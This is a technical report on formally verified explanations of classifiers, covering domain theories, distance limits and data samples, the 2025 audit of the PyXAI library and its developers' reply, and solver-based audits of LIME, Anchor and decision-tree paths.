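A developer may still want such inputs in the test, because the deployed program will accept a form with a mistake in it, and how the classifier responds to that form is part of its behavior. But the man can't use an explanation that depends on an impossible version of him.

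### Inputs that obey a domain theory

The auditor can instead count only inputs that satisfy a domain theory, a set of rules that excludes impossible combinations. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) treat the classifier as a partial function that assigns no class to impossible inputs. Their examples include the rules that doctors never prescribe certain drugs together and that some university courses have prerequisites.

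Some rules come from how a program stores the data. Gorji and Rubin mention a month stored as twelve yes-or-no features, exactly one of which must be "yes". Suppose the input is in March and the classifier would decide differently in July. If the solver may combine values freely, switching July on could be enough to change the decision, but the witness would then be in two months at once. Under the rule, March must also be switched off, so the explanation names two features for what most people would call one change.

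The lending rule shows how verdicts change when some inputs are excluded. The bank lends if the applicant has both a permanent job (x₁) and a guarantor (x₂), or has a house (x₃), so it refuses the applicant (1,0,0). Adding the constraint "if x₁ is 1, then x₂ equals x₃" means that, among people with a permanent job, those with a guarantor are exactly those with a house. This excludes two of the eight inputs, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1).

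| Named features | Verdict without the rule | Admitted witnesses under the rule | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | invalid | none | invalid |
| {1} | invalid | none | invalid |
| {2} | correct | none | invalid |
| {3} | correct | none | invalid |
| {1,2} | redundant | none | invalid |
| {1,3} | redundant | (0,0,1) | correct |
| {2,3} | redundant | (1,1,1) | correct |
| {1,2,3} | redundant | (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,1,1) | redundant |

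The rule reduces the number of valid subsets from six of the eight to three. Both explanations that were correct without the rule become invalid, because each relies on an excluded input. An auditor who ignored the rule would reject {2,3} as redundant, and one who applied it would reject {2} as false.

The explanation {1,3} is odd advice, because its witness is an applicant who has gained a house and lost her permanent job. Having the job does not count against her in the classifier's decision. The job appears in the explanation only because, under the rule, she can't keep it and gain a house without also gaining a guarantor.

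Under a domain theory, an explanation can include a feature that the classifier never uses. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a rule that if it rains, the road is wet. Suppose a classifier sets a speed limit from the rain alone, and today there is no rain and the road is dry. Under the rule, rain cannot start while the road stays dry, so the only correct contrastive explanation is {rain, wet road}. This is a fair description of how the day would have to differ, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which features the classifier uses. That developer would do better with a test that admits all combinations of feature values.

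Cooper and Amgoud call the corresponding abductive explanations superfluous. "The road is dry" guarantees the higher limit, but only because a dry road implies no rain. They discard an explanation when another covers all the same possible inputs and more, as "no rain" does here. The extra comparison makes explanations much harder to compute.

The auditor also has to avoid encoding the rules by giving every impossible input the class "refused". Gorji and Rubin show that this encoding produces longer abductive explanations than ignoring the rules altogether, and it can also make a contrastive audit accept an invalid explanation. Suppose an approved applicant has all three things, (1,1,1). Removing only the guarantor gives (1,0,1), which the classifier approves and the rule excludes, so {2} is invalid with or without the rule. If the formula treats (1,0,1) as refused, the solver returns it as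 a witness and the auditor wrongly calls {2} valid.

### Which rules to trust

Omitting one rule can change whether an explanation is judged correct or redundant. To exclude the impossible man in the census example, Yu and colleagues use the rule that every man listed as "not in family" is separated. They then give {marital status, relationship} as the correct explanation. Under this rule alone, however, changing only "not in family" to "husband" also raises the prediction, and the rule allows the resulting separated husband. {relationship} is therefore valid and the pair is redundant. The pair becomes correct only if the auditor adds a second rule, which Yu and colleagues state elsewhere, that every husband is married.

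Yu and colleagues prove that every explanation that is correct under a domain theory contains a set that is correct without the theory. But a set that is correct without the theory is not always contained in an explanation that is correct under it. In their counterexample, the class depends on whether the sum of three yes-or-no features a, b and c is odd, and the theory requires a to equal b. For the instance (1,1,1), {a} is correct without the theory. Under the theory, a and b can only change together, which never affects the class, so {c} is the only correct explanation. An auditor therefore cannot make {a} correct by adding features.

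Experts can write the rules, but Yu and colleagues extract them from data, keeping rules of the form "if these values, then that value" that hold without exception in the training set. They tested this on 62 versions of 24 public datasets and found about 2,100 rules per dataset on average. The rules were over 99% accurate on held-out data. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for ensembles of boosted trees on four of the datasets:

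| Dataset | Contrastive, without and with rules | Abductive, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1.10 and 2.13 | 5.02 and 2.84 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 1.06 and 1.15 | 3.91 and 3.09 |
| Lending | 1.00 and 2.04 | 1.99 and 1.80 |
| Recidivism | 1.17 and 1.67 | 6.04 and 4.04 |

When the test covers fewer inputs, fewer fixed values are enough to guarantee a class, but there are fewer ways to reach another class, so a contrastive explanation may need to change more values. In the lending data, changing one value was always enough to reach another class until the rules excluded many of the changed applicants.

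For the same reason, a domain theory makes "why?" explainers look better on validity and "why not?" explainers look worse. Rules can never raise the share of contrastive explanations that are valid. Anchor, a heuristic "why?" explainer, names features meant to guarantee the class. For boosted trees, the share of its explanations that did guarantee the class rose from 13.85% to 73% once Yu and colleagues applied their rules.

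Extracted rules can also exclude real people. A bachelor who lives alone breaks the rule that men outside a family are separated. With 2,000 rules, each slightly unreliable, a new applicant may well break at least one. If the excluded person was the only witness, the auditor will wrongly call a valid explanation invalid. The instance itself can break a rule. If all the features in that rule lie outside the explanation, no admitted witness can exist, whatever the classifier does, so an auditor should check the instance against the rules first.

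### Threshold conditions

When an explanation consists of threshold conditions instead of whole features, the auditor needs rules that exclude impossible combinations of conditions. For example, suppose a forest allows a medication if the patient is over 5 and either unvaccinated or not over 30. Its decision for an unvaccinated patient of 40 is positive. Reversing "over 5" while keeping "over 30" produces an impossible input, because no age is both over 30 and at most 5. The formula still gives a negative decision for that input, so without the rules "over 5" looks like a correct explanation.

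No age is both over 30 and not over 5, so nobody can run the deployed classifier on this supposed witness. That is worse than an improbable input, such as a married man outside a family, which somebody could still enter to see the classifier's output.

Adding a rule for each pair of neighbouring thresholds solves this. In this example, the rule is "if over 30, then over 5". A feature with ten thresholds needs nine such rules. With the rule, reversing "over 5" alone is invalid, and reversing both "over 5" and "over 30" is correct, though it was redundant without the rule. These rules follow from arithmetic, so auditors have no reason to disagree about them, unlike rules about families or jobs. PyXAI uses a domain theory for this purpose.

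### Inputs within a set distance of the instance

For large neural networks, searching all inputs is usually too slow, so researchers often admit only those close to the instance. With a distance measure and a radius ε, the condition for a weak distance-restricted contrastive explanation is:

∃x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ c ]

As before, a correct explanation also has no valid proper subset. The distance ‖x − v‖ may be the largest change in any one feature, the sum of all the changes, or the number of features that change.

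A witness within the radius is what machine-learning security researchers call an adversarial example, a nearby input that gets another class. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) state in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that the features an adversarial example changes form a valid set, and that every valid set has an adversarial example as its witness. An auditor can therefore use existing programs that search for adversarial examples. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, such a program must be sound and complete, so that it reports only genuine examples and finds one whenever one exists. It must also let the user fix chosen features.

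The radius can decide the verdict. Recall the bank that adds income in thousands to five times the years of employment and lends at a total of 60. The applicant has an income of 40 and two years of employment, for a total of 50. If no single feature may change by more than ε, the correct explanations are:

| Radius ε | Correct explanations |
|---|---|
| below 1.67 | none |
| from 1.67 to just under 2 | {income, employment} |
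| from 2 to just under 10 | {employment} |
| 10 or more | {income} and {employment} |

As the radius grows, {income, employment} goes from invalid to correct to redundant. The result also depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in single pounds, a radius of 10 would allow a raise of only £10, and {income} would be invalid.

A set that is valid within the radius is also valid over all inputs, because its witness still exists. The other verdicts can change. A set that is correct within the radius may be redundant over all inputs, and a set that is invalid within the radius may have a witness outside it. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes the restriction as trading global validity for the use of off-the-shelf robustness tools.

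Even with those tools, the deletion loop would need one call for each pixel in an image. Izza and Marques-Silva use binary search instead. Their algorithm orders the features and finds the shortest run from the start of the list that allows an adversarial example when its features are free to change. The last feature in the run is necessary, and every feature after it can stay fixed. The algorithm then repeats the search on the features before it. The number of calls grows with the size of the explanation times the logarithm of the number of features.

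Their faster version, SwiftCXp, tests several stretches of the list in parallel and can also test a batch of single features at once. If fixing each one alone rules out all adversarial examples, every feature in the batch is necessary, and the program adds them all at once. They compared the two algorithms on networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), with a limit of four hours per image. SwiftCXp ran 30 processes at a time. The averages for binary search include only the runs that finished.

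| Network | Radius | Binary search: timed out | Binary search: mean time | SwiftCXp: mean time | Pixels or values in SwiftCXp's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, dense | 0.15 | 100% | – | 68.4 s | 216 |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.008 | 100% | – | 17.9 s | 130 |
| MNIST, dense | 0.08 | 20% | 610.7 s | 588.1 s | 186 |
| MNIST, small dense | 0.08 | 35% | 75.1 s | 91.3 s | 66 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.15 | 100% | – | 932.8 s | 572 |

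SwiftCXp's main advantage is that it finished every test. Where binary search also finished, the average times were close, despite the 30 processes. Binary search was probably a weak baseline for explanations this long, because on the dense MNIST network it made 1,235 calls on average, while trying the 784 pixels one by one would have taken at most 784 calls.

The last explanation in the table includes 572 of an image's 784 pixels. The radius allows each pixel to change only a little, so a great many have to change together. Even if an auditor found all 572 necessary, a person would learn almost nothing from the list.

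The tools are complete only if they have enough time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, note that programs that check large networks routinely stop at a time limit. They computed an abductive explanation for a digit classified by a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units. With the usual method, which keeps every feature whose test timed out, the explanation covered a large part of the image. They propose sorting the features into three groups instead: those the verifier has proved unnecessary, those for which it has found a change of class, and those it has not resolved.

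When a program can't determine whether a feature is needed, how it treats that feature can affect later tests. In a nine-feature example by De Palma and colleagues, the test of feature 7 timed out. The program proved that feature 8 could be left out of the explanation when it kept feature 7 fixed, but when it let feature 7 vary, it found a change of class and included feature 8. In a contrastive audit, the auditor can likewise mark each named feature as needed, not needed or unknown.

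Some researchers restrict the class as well as the distance. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) look for features of a stop sign that can all change by up to ε without making "60 kph" as likely as "stop". In this report's terms, they prove that a set of features is invalid as an answer to "why not 60 kph?" within that radius. This is useful to somebody worried about that one mistake, but it doesn't rule out a change to some third sign.

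### Inputs in a data sample

The auditor can also restrict the test to a finite list of inputs, such as past applicants. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, show that explanations can then be computed without a solver or access to the classifier's code. The program compares the instance with each record that has a different class. The features that differ form a valid set, and the correct explanations are the sets that contain no other such set.

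In their example there are seven records with four yes-or-no features. The instance is (1,1,1,1), with class 1, and four records have class 0:

| Record with class 0 | Features that differ | Verdict within the sample |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | {1,2,3,4} | redundant |
| (0,0,1,0) | {1,2,4} | redundant |
| (0,0,1,1) | {1,2} | correct |
| (0,1,1,0) | {1,4} | correct |

For m features and n records, the time to find one correct explanation grows in proportion to mn, and the time to find all of them grows in proportion to mn². Marques-Silva and colleagues tested this on 30 datasets with 10 to 250 features and from 1,000 to over a million records. Finding one explanation took at most 16.3 seconds, not counting the initial comparison with the records. Finding all of them took more than 250 seconds on only seven datasets, but the slowest took 31,176 seconds, almost nine hours.

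Using only real records also excludes impossible people without any rules. But the auditor can no longer conclude that an explanation is minimal for the classifier. A decision tree trained on the seven records uses only feature 1, so for the tree {1} is the only correct explanation, and both {1,2} and {1,4} are redundant. The auditor can't see this from the sample because it has no record of (0,1,1,1).

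More data can change the verdict in the same way. When Marques-Silva and colleagues add the other nine possible records, {2} becomes correct and {1,2} becomes redundant. Adding records can make an invalid set valid, but it can't make a valid set invalid, because the valid set's witness stays in the sample.

Validity also depends on where the classes come from. In the full data, (0,1,1,1) has class 1, while the tree gives it class 0. So {1} is valid for the tree but invalid for the data. To judge explanations of a classifier, an auditor must label the records with the classifier's output, not the actual outcomes.

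Numerical features also cause difficulty because Marques-Silva and colleagues count two values as different unless they are exactly equal, so incomes of 40,000 and 40,001 differ. In a table full of numerical features, almost every record differs from the instance in nearly every feature, and short explanations will rarely have a witness. Grouping the values into ranges would help, but the verdict would then depend on the ranges chosen.

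Abductive explanations lose more when a sample is used. Cooper and Amgoud find that sampling makes them much easier to compute but sacrifices a kind of coherence between them. In the seven records, "feature 1 is 0" always goes with class 0, and "features 2 and 4 are 1" always goes with class 1. The unrecorded input (0,1,1,1) fits both explanations, although they imply different classes.

### What an audit report has to state

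Two auditors can test the same explanation of the same classifier and correctly reach different verdicts. To let somebody else reproduce a verdict, the report has to define the admitted inputs precisely:

| Admitted inputs | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| All combinations | the range of every feature, and whether it takes whole numbers only |
| A domain theory | every rule, where it came from, and how many instances broke one |
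| Inputs near the instance | the distance measure, the radius and the units or scaling of each feature |
| A data sample | the records, the source of their classes, and when two values count as equal |

For threshold conditions, the report should also list the thresholds and confirm that the solver applied the rules that connect them. If a solver or network verifier did the search, the report should give its name, version and time limit, and the number of explanations it left undecided, since a faster computer or a longer limit may settle some of them.

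The auditor should publish the witnesses too. A reader who prefers different rules or a smaller radius can then check whether each witness is still admitted. If so, the set is also valid under the reader's choice; otherwise the reader has to rerun the search, because another witness may exist.

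## The 2025 audit of PyXAI and its authors' reply

On PyXAI's home page, the developers call correctness "paramount" for high-risk uses. They contrast the library with SHAP and LIME, two popular tools that estimate how much each feature matters, and cite work by Marques-Silva, Huang and Ignatiev on the misconceptions behind such tools. In November 2025, those three researchers and Izza published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, which reported incorrect explanations from PyXAI.

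The developers also write on the home page that an explanation is incorrect if two inputs share it but get different classes. This test catches false abductive explanations but not redundant ones, so the developers promise validity there but not minimality. They promise minimality in their definitions of particular kinds of explanation.

### What the auditors counted

The auditors tested PyXAI's explanations of tree ensembles against the feature-based definitions of WAXp, AXp, WCXp and CXp. They reported what percentage of each kind of explanation was redundant and what percentage of the abductive explanations was false. They also described three small models on which PyXAI made errors. In one random forest, a tied vote caused the error. In a second random forest and a set of boosted trees, PyXAI returned an invalid contrastive explanation.

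The developers of PyXAI replied on the library's website. They read the auditors' tables as showing few false abductive explanations but many failures of minimality. They accepted one bug, attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions, and said that the invalid contrastive explanations disappear when the library is used as intended. They also rebuilt the three small models and published the files with their fix, so anyone can rerun the examples.

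### The tied vote

PyXAI's *Random Forest Explanations* states that a forest with two classes predicts class 1 if more than half of its trees vote for class 1, and class 0 otherwise, so a tie goes to class 0. In their reply, the developers admit that the library did not apply this tie-breaking rule properly and that some explanations were incorrect as a result.

They don't describe the faulty code, but a forest of two trees is enough to show how such a mistake can cause wrong explanations. Suppose one tree votes to lend if the applicant has a permanent job, and the other if she has a guarantor. An applicant with both gets the loan. If she loses either one, the vote is tied and the bank refuses her. Now suppose the explainer's formula recognises a refusal only when more than half of the trees vote for it:

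| Explanations of the approval | With ties counted as refusals | With ties overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {job, guarantor} | {job} and {guarantor} |
| Contrastive | {job} and {guarantor} | {job, guarantor} |

The abductive explanation {job} is false, because the bank refuses somebody who has a job but no guarantor. The contrastive explanation {job, guarantor} is redundant, because losing either one changes the decision. The same mistake about ties therefore causes both kinds of error. Both features are yes-or-no, so the verdicts are the same whether the auditor works with features or with threshold conditions.

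The developers link the bug only to the false abductive explanations. If their contrastive search used the same faulty formula, the bug also caused some of the redundant contrastive explanations in the audit, rather than a difference in definitions.

Audemard and colleagues still used a formula of this kind in their April 2026 slides, after the fix. To describe the inputs that get class 0, they require more than m/2 of the m trees to vote for class 0. Their example has three trees, so no tie can occur, but a program applying the formula to 100 trees would miss every input on which the trees split 50–50. The released code may well be right, but the error is evidently easy to make.

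The developers expect such errors to become rarer as the number of trees grows. This is plausible, because an exact tie is only one of many possible results in a large forest, but they report no experiment testing it. Ties may also be more common when computing explanations than in ordinary predictions. An explainer that searches for a subset-minimal abductive explanation drops conditions until it can't drop another without losing the guarantee, so the solver ends up checking the inputs on which the vote is closest.

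Users who could not update could have avoided the problem by training an odd number of trees. But the default is 100, and the handwritten-digit forest in PyXAI's documentation uses that default.

### Whether the definition explains the redundancy

The developers' medication example shows that an explanation can be minimal over conditions but redundant over features, which makes their account of the minimality failures credible. But this is a single constructed example, and they don't report how many of the auditors' cases their account covers.

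The difference in definitions can't account for a false abductive explanation, because an explanation that is false over features is also false over conditions. Suppose that PyXAI returns the conditions "over 5" and "unvaccinated" for a patient of 25. Everybody who is 25 and unvaccinated meets both conditions, so if an auditor finds somebody with those values and a different class, that person is also a counterexample to the conditions. The same holds for invalid contrastive explanations, provided that PyXAI counts only possible inputs.

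An explanation can name an unnecessary feature without containing an unnecessary condition, as in the medication example. It can also contain an unnecessary condition when every feature it names is necessary. For example, in "income at least 20 and income at least 30", the first condition is unnecessary because the second implies it. An auditor who looks only at the features sees {income} and may find nothing wrong. The audit could therefore have overstated the number of redundant explanations under PyXAI's definition, but it could also have missed some.

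To find out, an auditor would have to test the conditions by removing each one in turn with the domain theory switched on. Reporting results separately for datasets that have only unrelated yes-or-no features would also help, because the two definitions agree on such data, so any redundant explanation there must have another cause.

### The invalid contrastive explanations

In the auditors' random-forest example, PyXAI's contrastive explanation was {1}, a single condition comparing feature 1 with 6.5. The developers agree that this explanation is wrong, but say that the library doesn't return it when it takes the domain theory into account. It then returns a correct explanation, a condition comparing feature 7 with 0.411. The developers say that using the domain theory also eliminates the invalid explanation for boosted trees, but they don't say what replaces it.

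A forest of three trees shows how an impossible combination can lead an explainer to the wrong feature. The first tree votes to lend if the applicant's income is at least 30. The second, oddly, votes to lend if it is below 20. The third votes to lend if she has repaid an earlier loan. She has an income of 18 and has not repaid a loan:

| Case | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
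| The applicant as she is | refuse | lend | refuse | refuse |
| Only "at least 30" reversed | lend | lend | refuse | lend |
| Income of 25 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Income of 35 | lend | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Earlier loan repaid | refuse | lend | lend | lend |

In the second row, her income is both at least 30 and below 20. Without a domain theory, the explainer can count this row as a witness and return "income at least 30". No real income would get her the loan, so {income} is invalid. With the theory, the explainer must reject the row, and repaying the loan becomes the only correct explanation. In the developers' account of the auditors' example, a condition on one feature similarly replaces a condition on another.

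So the developers have a good explanation for these two failures, but users have to switch the theory on. According to PyXAI's documentation page for random forests, *Class ExplainerRF (extends Explainer)*, the library builds the theory from feature types that the user declares when creating the explainer. The function that looks for the most general abductive explanations stops with an error if no theory exists. The page lists no such error for the contrastive function, although in their reply the developers call the theory "crucial" to correctness.

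The documentation gives mixed guidance. On the page about contrastive reasons for boosted trees, PyXAI's developers write that it is "better to activate the theory", which sounds like advice rather than a condition for a correct answer. On the corresponding page for random forests, neither example declares any feature types, even though one uses numerical pixel values. A user who copied that example would compute contrastive explanations without the theory.

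The formula on both pages also omits the theory, so "income at least 30", the explanation that the developers call erroneous, satisfies it in the three-tree forest. The sentence below the formula mentions a changed "instance", which a reader could take to mean a possible one, but the formula doesn't require the instance to be possible.

The auditors had less excuse than an ordinary user. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, the developers added theories in version 1.0.0 to avoid "impossible explanations", before they published the release that responded to the audit. As the developers point out in their reply, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had also co-written the study of domain rules by Yu and colleagues. A fair audit would have tested PyXAI with the theory on and off. The result with the theory off would still have been worth publishing, because the library's own example runs that way.

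Declaring feature types can also change what counts as a feature. In PyXAI's example with criminal reoffending data, five of the table's 11 columns record race and two record age. Once the types are declared, the library treats the columns as six features. An auditor who counted columns would be judging a different explanation from the one the user sees.

A reader could also easily get the wrong advice from that example. PyXAI lists the person's race and the condition "Number_of_Priors < 28.0", so the number of prior offences would apparently have to rise from 0 to at least 28, but the text underneath gives "at least 4". The 4 may be left over from an earlier run with a different model. If PyXAI also printed the changed input, the reader could check which number was right.

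### Time limits and the choice of function

PyXAI's developers warn that a contrastive search that reaches its time limit may return redundant conditions, or an empty list if it has found nothing. The solver must find an input of the other class and tries to keep as many of the instance's conditions as it can. If it stops early, it returns the best input found so far, which may change more conditions than necessary. That input is still a witness, so a time limit can explain a redundant answer but not an invalid one.

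The user has to check whether the search finished, because the library records a timeout separately from the explanation. An auditor who looked only at the returned conditions would mistake an unfinished search for a minimality bug. Worse, if the list was empty because the solver had no answer yet, the auditor might record an invalid explanation. The developers don't mention time limits in their reply, so they apparently don't blame timeouts for the auditors' results.

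For abductive explanations, the verdict can also depend on which function the auditor uses. PyXAI calls an ordinary abductive explanation over conditions a "sufficient reason". It also offers a "majoritary reason", which must guarantee the votes of more than half of the trees, each considered separately. A majoritary reason is quicker to compute, but it can include conditions that aren't needed for the forest's overall prediction.

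Audemard and colleagues give an example with three trees and four yes-or-no features, all equal to 1. The forest predicts class 1. Fixing features 1 and 4 is enough to guarantee this:

| Features 2 and 3 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tree 1 and tree 3 can each vote for class 0, but never on the same input. A method that considers the trees separately misses this. It can guarantee only tree 2's vote, so it also fixes feature 3 to guarantee tree 1's vote. The resulting reason, {1,3,4}, is minimal by the definition of a majoritary reason but redundant as an abductive explanation. An auditor who checked majoritary reasons for this redundancy would find many failures, although the developers never promised to avoid such redundancy.

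PyXAI has a function for checking majoritary reasons, but it can't replace an audit. It first checks that the guarantee holds, then tries removing conditions at random, up to 50 times by default. If one of an explanation's 80 conditions were unnecessary, the function would miss it in 30 cases out of 80, even if each attempt removed a different condition.

### Whether a check against the wrong definition is unsound

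The developers conclude that checking an algorithm against the wrong specification is not a sound test of its correctness. They are right about minimality, because if a program promises only that no condition is unnecessary, an unnecessary feature doesn't prove that the program has a bug. The auditors should at least have reported such cases as a difference between two definitions.

However, an auditor can use a specification other than the program's own, as long as any failure under it is also a failure under the program's own. The auditors used what the developers consider the wrong specification and still found a real bug, because a false abductive explanation is false under both definitions.

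The developers should also have made the right specification easier to find. They cite a 2023 conference paper for their definitions, but the formula in their manual omits the domain theory, which they say correctness depends on. The manual's page on random forests describes a sufficient reason as "(typically)" minimal, so an auditor can't tell whether a redundant one is a bug. Auditors should quote the specification they are testing against, and the developers have to state it clearly enough for them to do so.

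The evidence supports different conclusions about the different results:

| Result | Classification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False explanations after tied votes | bug under any definition | The developers admitted it and changed the code. |
| Redundant features where no condition is redundant | failure under the feature-based definition only | The medication example shows that this occurs, but not how often. |
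| Invalid contrastive explanations in the two small models | depends on the domain theory | The developers report that both disappear with the theory on. |
| Redundant conditions after a timeout | depends on the time limit | The developers warn of this in the manual; nobody has linked it to the audit's results. |

Some of the auditors' redundant explanations may belong in the first row because of the tie-breaking bug, or they may have a cause that neither side has identified.

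### After the reply

The developers fixed the tie-breaking rule in version 1.1.1. The release notes for PyXAI 2.0.0 list further corrections that the reply doesn't mention. One concerns XGBoost, a library for training boosted trees. An XGBoost model adds the outputs of its trees to a starting value called the base score. PyXAI had supported XGBoost only up to version 1.7.3. With newer versions, which store the base score differently, PyXAI produced incorrect predictions and explanations.

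For two classes, XGBoost converts the base score b into ln(b/(1 − b)) and adds the result to the trees' outputs. If b is 0.3, the converted score is about −0.85. If the trees' outputs add up to 0.5, the total is about −0.35 and the model predicts class 0. A program that left out the converted score would get 0.5 and explain a prediction of class 1, so its explanation would be about the wrong classifier under either definition.

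Audemard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PyXAI ensures faithful explanations by using the model itself. That is true only if PyXAI's copy of the model matches the original. An auditor can often catch a mismatch without a solver, by running many inputs through both and comparing the classes. Version 2.0.0 also corrected how PyXAI handles discrete feature values in models from LightGBM, another library for boosted trees.

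The auditors don't seem to have answered the reply. In his 2026 overview, Marques-Silva cites the audit as showing that publicly available logic-based explainers can have bugs, and doesn't mention the developers' objections. The tie-breaking bug alone justifies that claim. Marques-Silva also accepts that explanations can use comparisons other than "equals", which brings him closer to the PyXAI developers' view of what an explanation may contain.

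Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full audit with the tie-breaking rule fixed, the domain theory switched on and each condition tested separately, so the number of redundant explanations that are bugs by PyXAI's own definition is still unknown.

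## What audits of other explainers have found

An explainer can do well on validity and badly on minimality, or the other way round. Researchers used a solver to test two popular heuristic explainers and found that most of the explanations were invalid. They also tested the paths of decision trees, where every explanation was valid but many were redundant. Both studies mainly concern abductive explanations, which name feature values of the input that should guarantee the class, so their percentages don't measure how often contrastive explanations are wrong, although some of the results carry over.

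### Heuristic explainers tested on boosted trees

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested LIME and Anchor on boosted trees, in what they believed to be the first audit of its kind. LIME estimates how much each feature influences the class near the instance and returns the most influential ones. Anchor looks for a few feature values that go with the class in nearly all of the similar inputs it samples. Neither tool searches every possible input, so the researchers did that with a solver, in three steps:

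1. To validate an explanation, they fixed the named features and had the solver look for an input of another class. If it found one, they called the explanation "optimistic", because it named too few features to guarantee the class. An optimistic explanation is an invalid one.
2. To repair an optimistic explanation, they started from all the features of the instance and dropped each one that the guarantee didn't need. They tried the features outside the explanation first, so as to keep more of the original ones.
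3. To refine an explanation that had passed step 1, they tried to drop each named feature. If they could drop one, the explanation was "pessimistic", which means redundant. If they couldn't, it was "realistic", or correct.

Their example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, each tree asks one question, and the class with the highest score wins:

| Class | Question | Score for a pit viper | Score for a toad |
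|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Does it have a tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Does it have feathers? | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Does it have six legs? | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Does it have fins? | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Does it have a backbone? | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Does it give milk? | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Is it venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchor explained this by the viper's values for hair, milk, teeth and fins. The toad has the same four values, but the model scores it highest for "amphibian", so the explanation is invalid. It also contains useless features, since no tree tests hair or teeth. The audit would record only that the explanation is invalid, because only valid explanations are checked for redundant features.

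The repaired explanation keeps milk and fins, drops hair and teeth, and adds feathers, backbone, legs and tail. These six values guarantee "reptile" even for a snake that isn't venomous, because the snake's reptile score of −0.0445 is still the highest of its seven scores.

For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble on each of five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. They then tested one explanation from each tool for every distinct input:

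| Dataset | Inputs | LIME: invalid | LIME: redundant | LIME: correct | Anchor: invalid | Anchor: redundant | Anchor: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
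| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Across all 15,467 inputs, about 61% of LIME's explanations and 64% of Anchor's were invalid. The shares of redundant explanations are small mainly because so few explanations were valid. For the German credit data, 147 of LIME's 1,000 explanations were valid, and 146 of those were redundant.

Anchor probably did well on the lending data because one or two features usually determine the class there. Its explanations averaged 1.3 features originally and 1.4 after repair or refinement. On the German data, the average rose from 2.2 to 9.0. Across the five datasets, the larger the gap between the two averages, the more of Anchor's explanations were invalid.

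LIME had fewer invalid explanations than Anchor on four of the five datasets, although an earlier comparison had found Anchor more accurate. But the test gave LIME an advantage. Users have to set the number of features LIME returns, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of a correct explanation they had already computed. Anchor sets the number itself, and it usually returned too few features. Some of LIME's explanations were still redundant. In each such case, there was a correct explanation shorter than the one used to set the size.

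Validating an explanation took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on average for four of the datasets, less time than LIME took to produce it. For the German data, validation took 1.33 seconds and repair took 8.26 seconds.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they come from small ensembles and the 2019 versions of the tools. They also depend on allowing every combination of feature values, which neither tool was designed to cover. In the later test by Yu and colleagues, Anchor did even worse over all inputs but much better once they excluded combinations that broke the rules in the data.

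### Redundant paths in decision trees

A path through a decision tree is always a valid abductive explanation. If every feature on the path keeps its value, the input reaches the same leaf and gets the same class. Decision trees are therefore well suited to studying redundancy on its own.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use the tree from the reading example, which has four paths:

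| Path | Class |
|---|---|
| long | skips |
| short, new thread | reads |
| short, follow-up, known author | reads |
| short, follow-up, unknown author | skips |

For a short follow-up by a known author, the path includes all three features. But the tree also predicts "reads" for a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, so the thread feature is unnecessary and {length, author} is the correct explanation. The tree tests the thread only because the result determines whether it also has to test the author.

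Better training can't always prevent this. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has at least one of ten kinds of collateral. A decision tree for this rule tests for one kind at a time, approving the loan if the applicant has it and testing for another if not. An applicant who has only the last kind tested gets the loan by a path that names all ten features, although the last feature alone guarantees the loan. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that represents such a rule exactly, even the smallest possible one, has a path like this. With m features, m − 1 of those on the path are redundant.

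To find out how common redundancy is in practice, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with 2 to 58 features. They used two programs. Interpretable AI aims to produce trees that people can understand, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. ITI is an older program, which they ran with pruning to keep the trees small. They then checked each path for features that the guarantee didn't need:

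| Average over the trees | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that are redundant | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow a redundant path | 20.1% | 37.7% |

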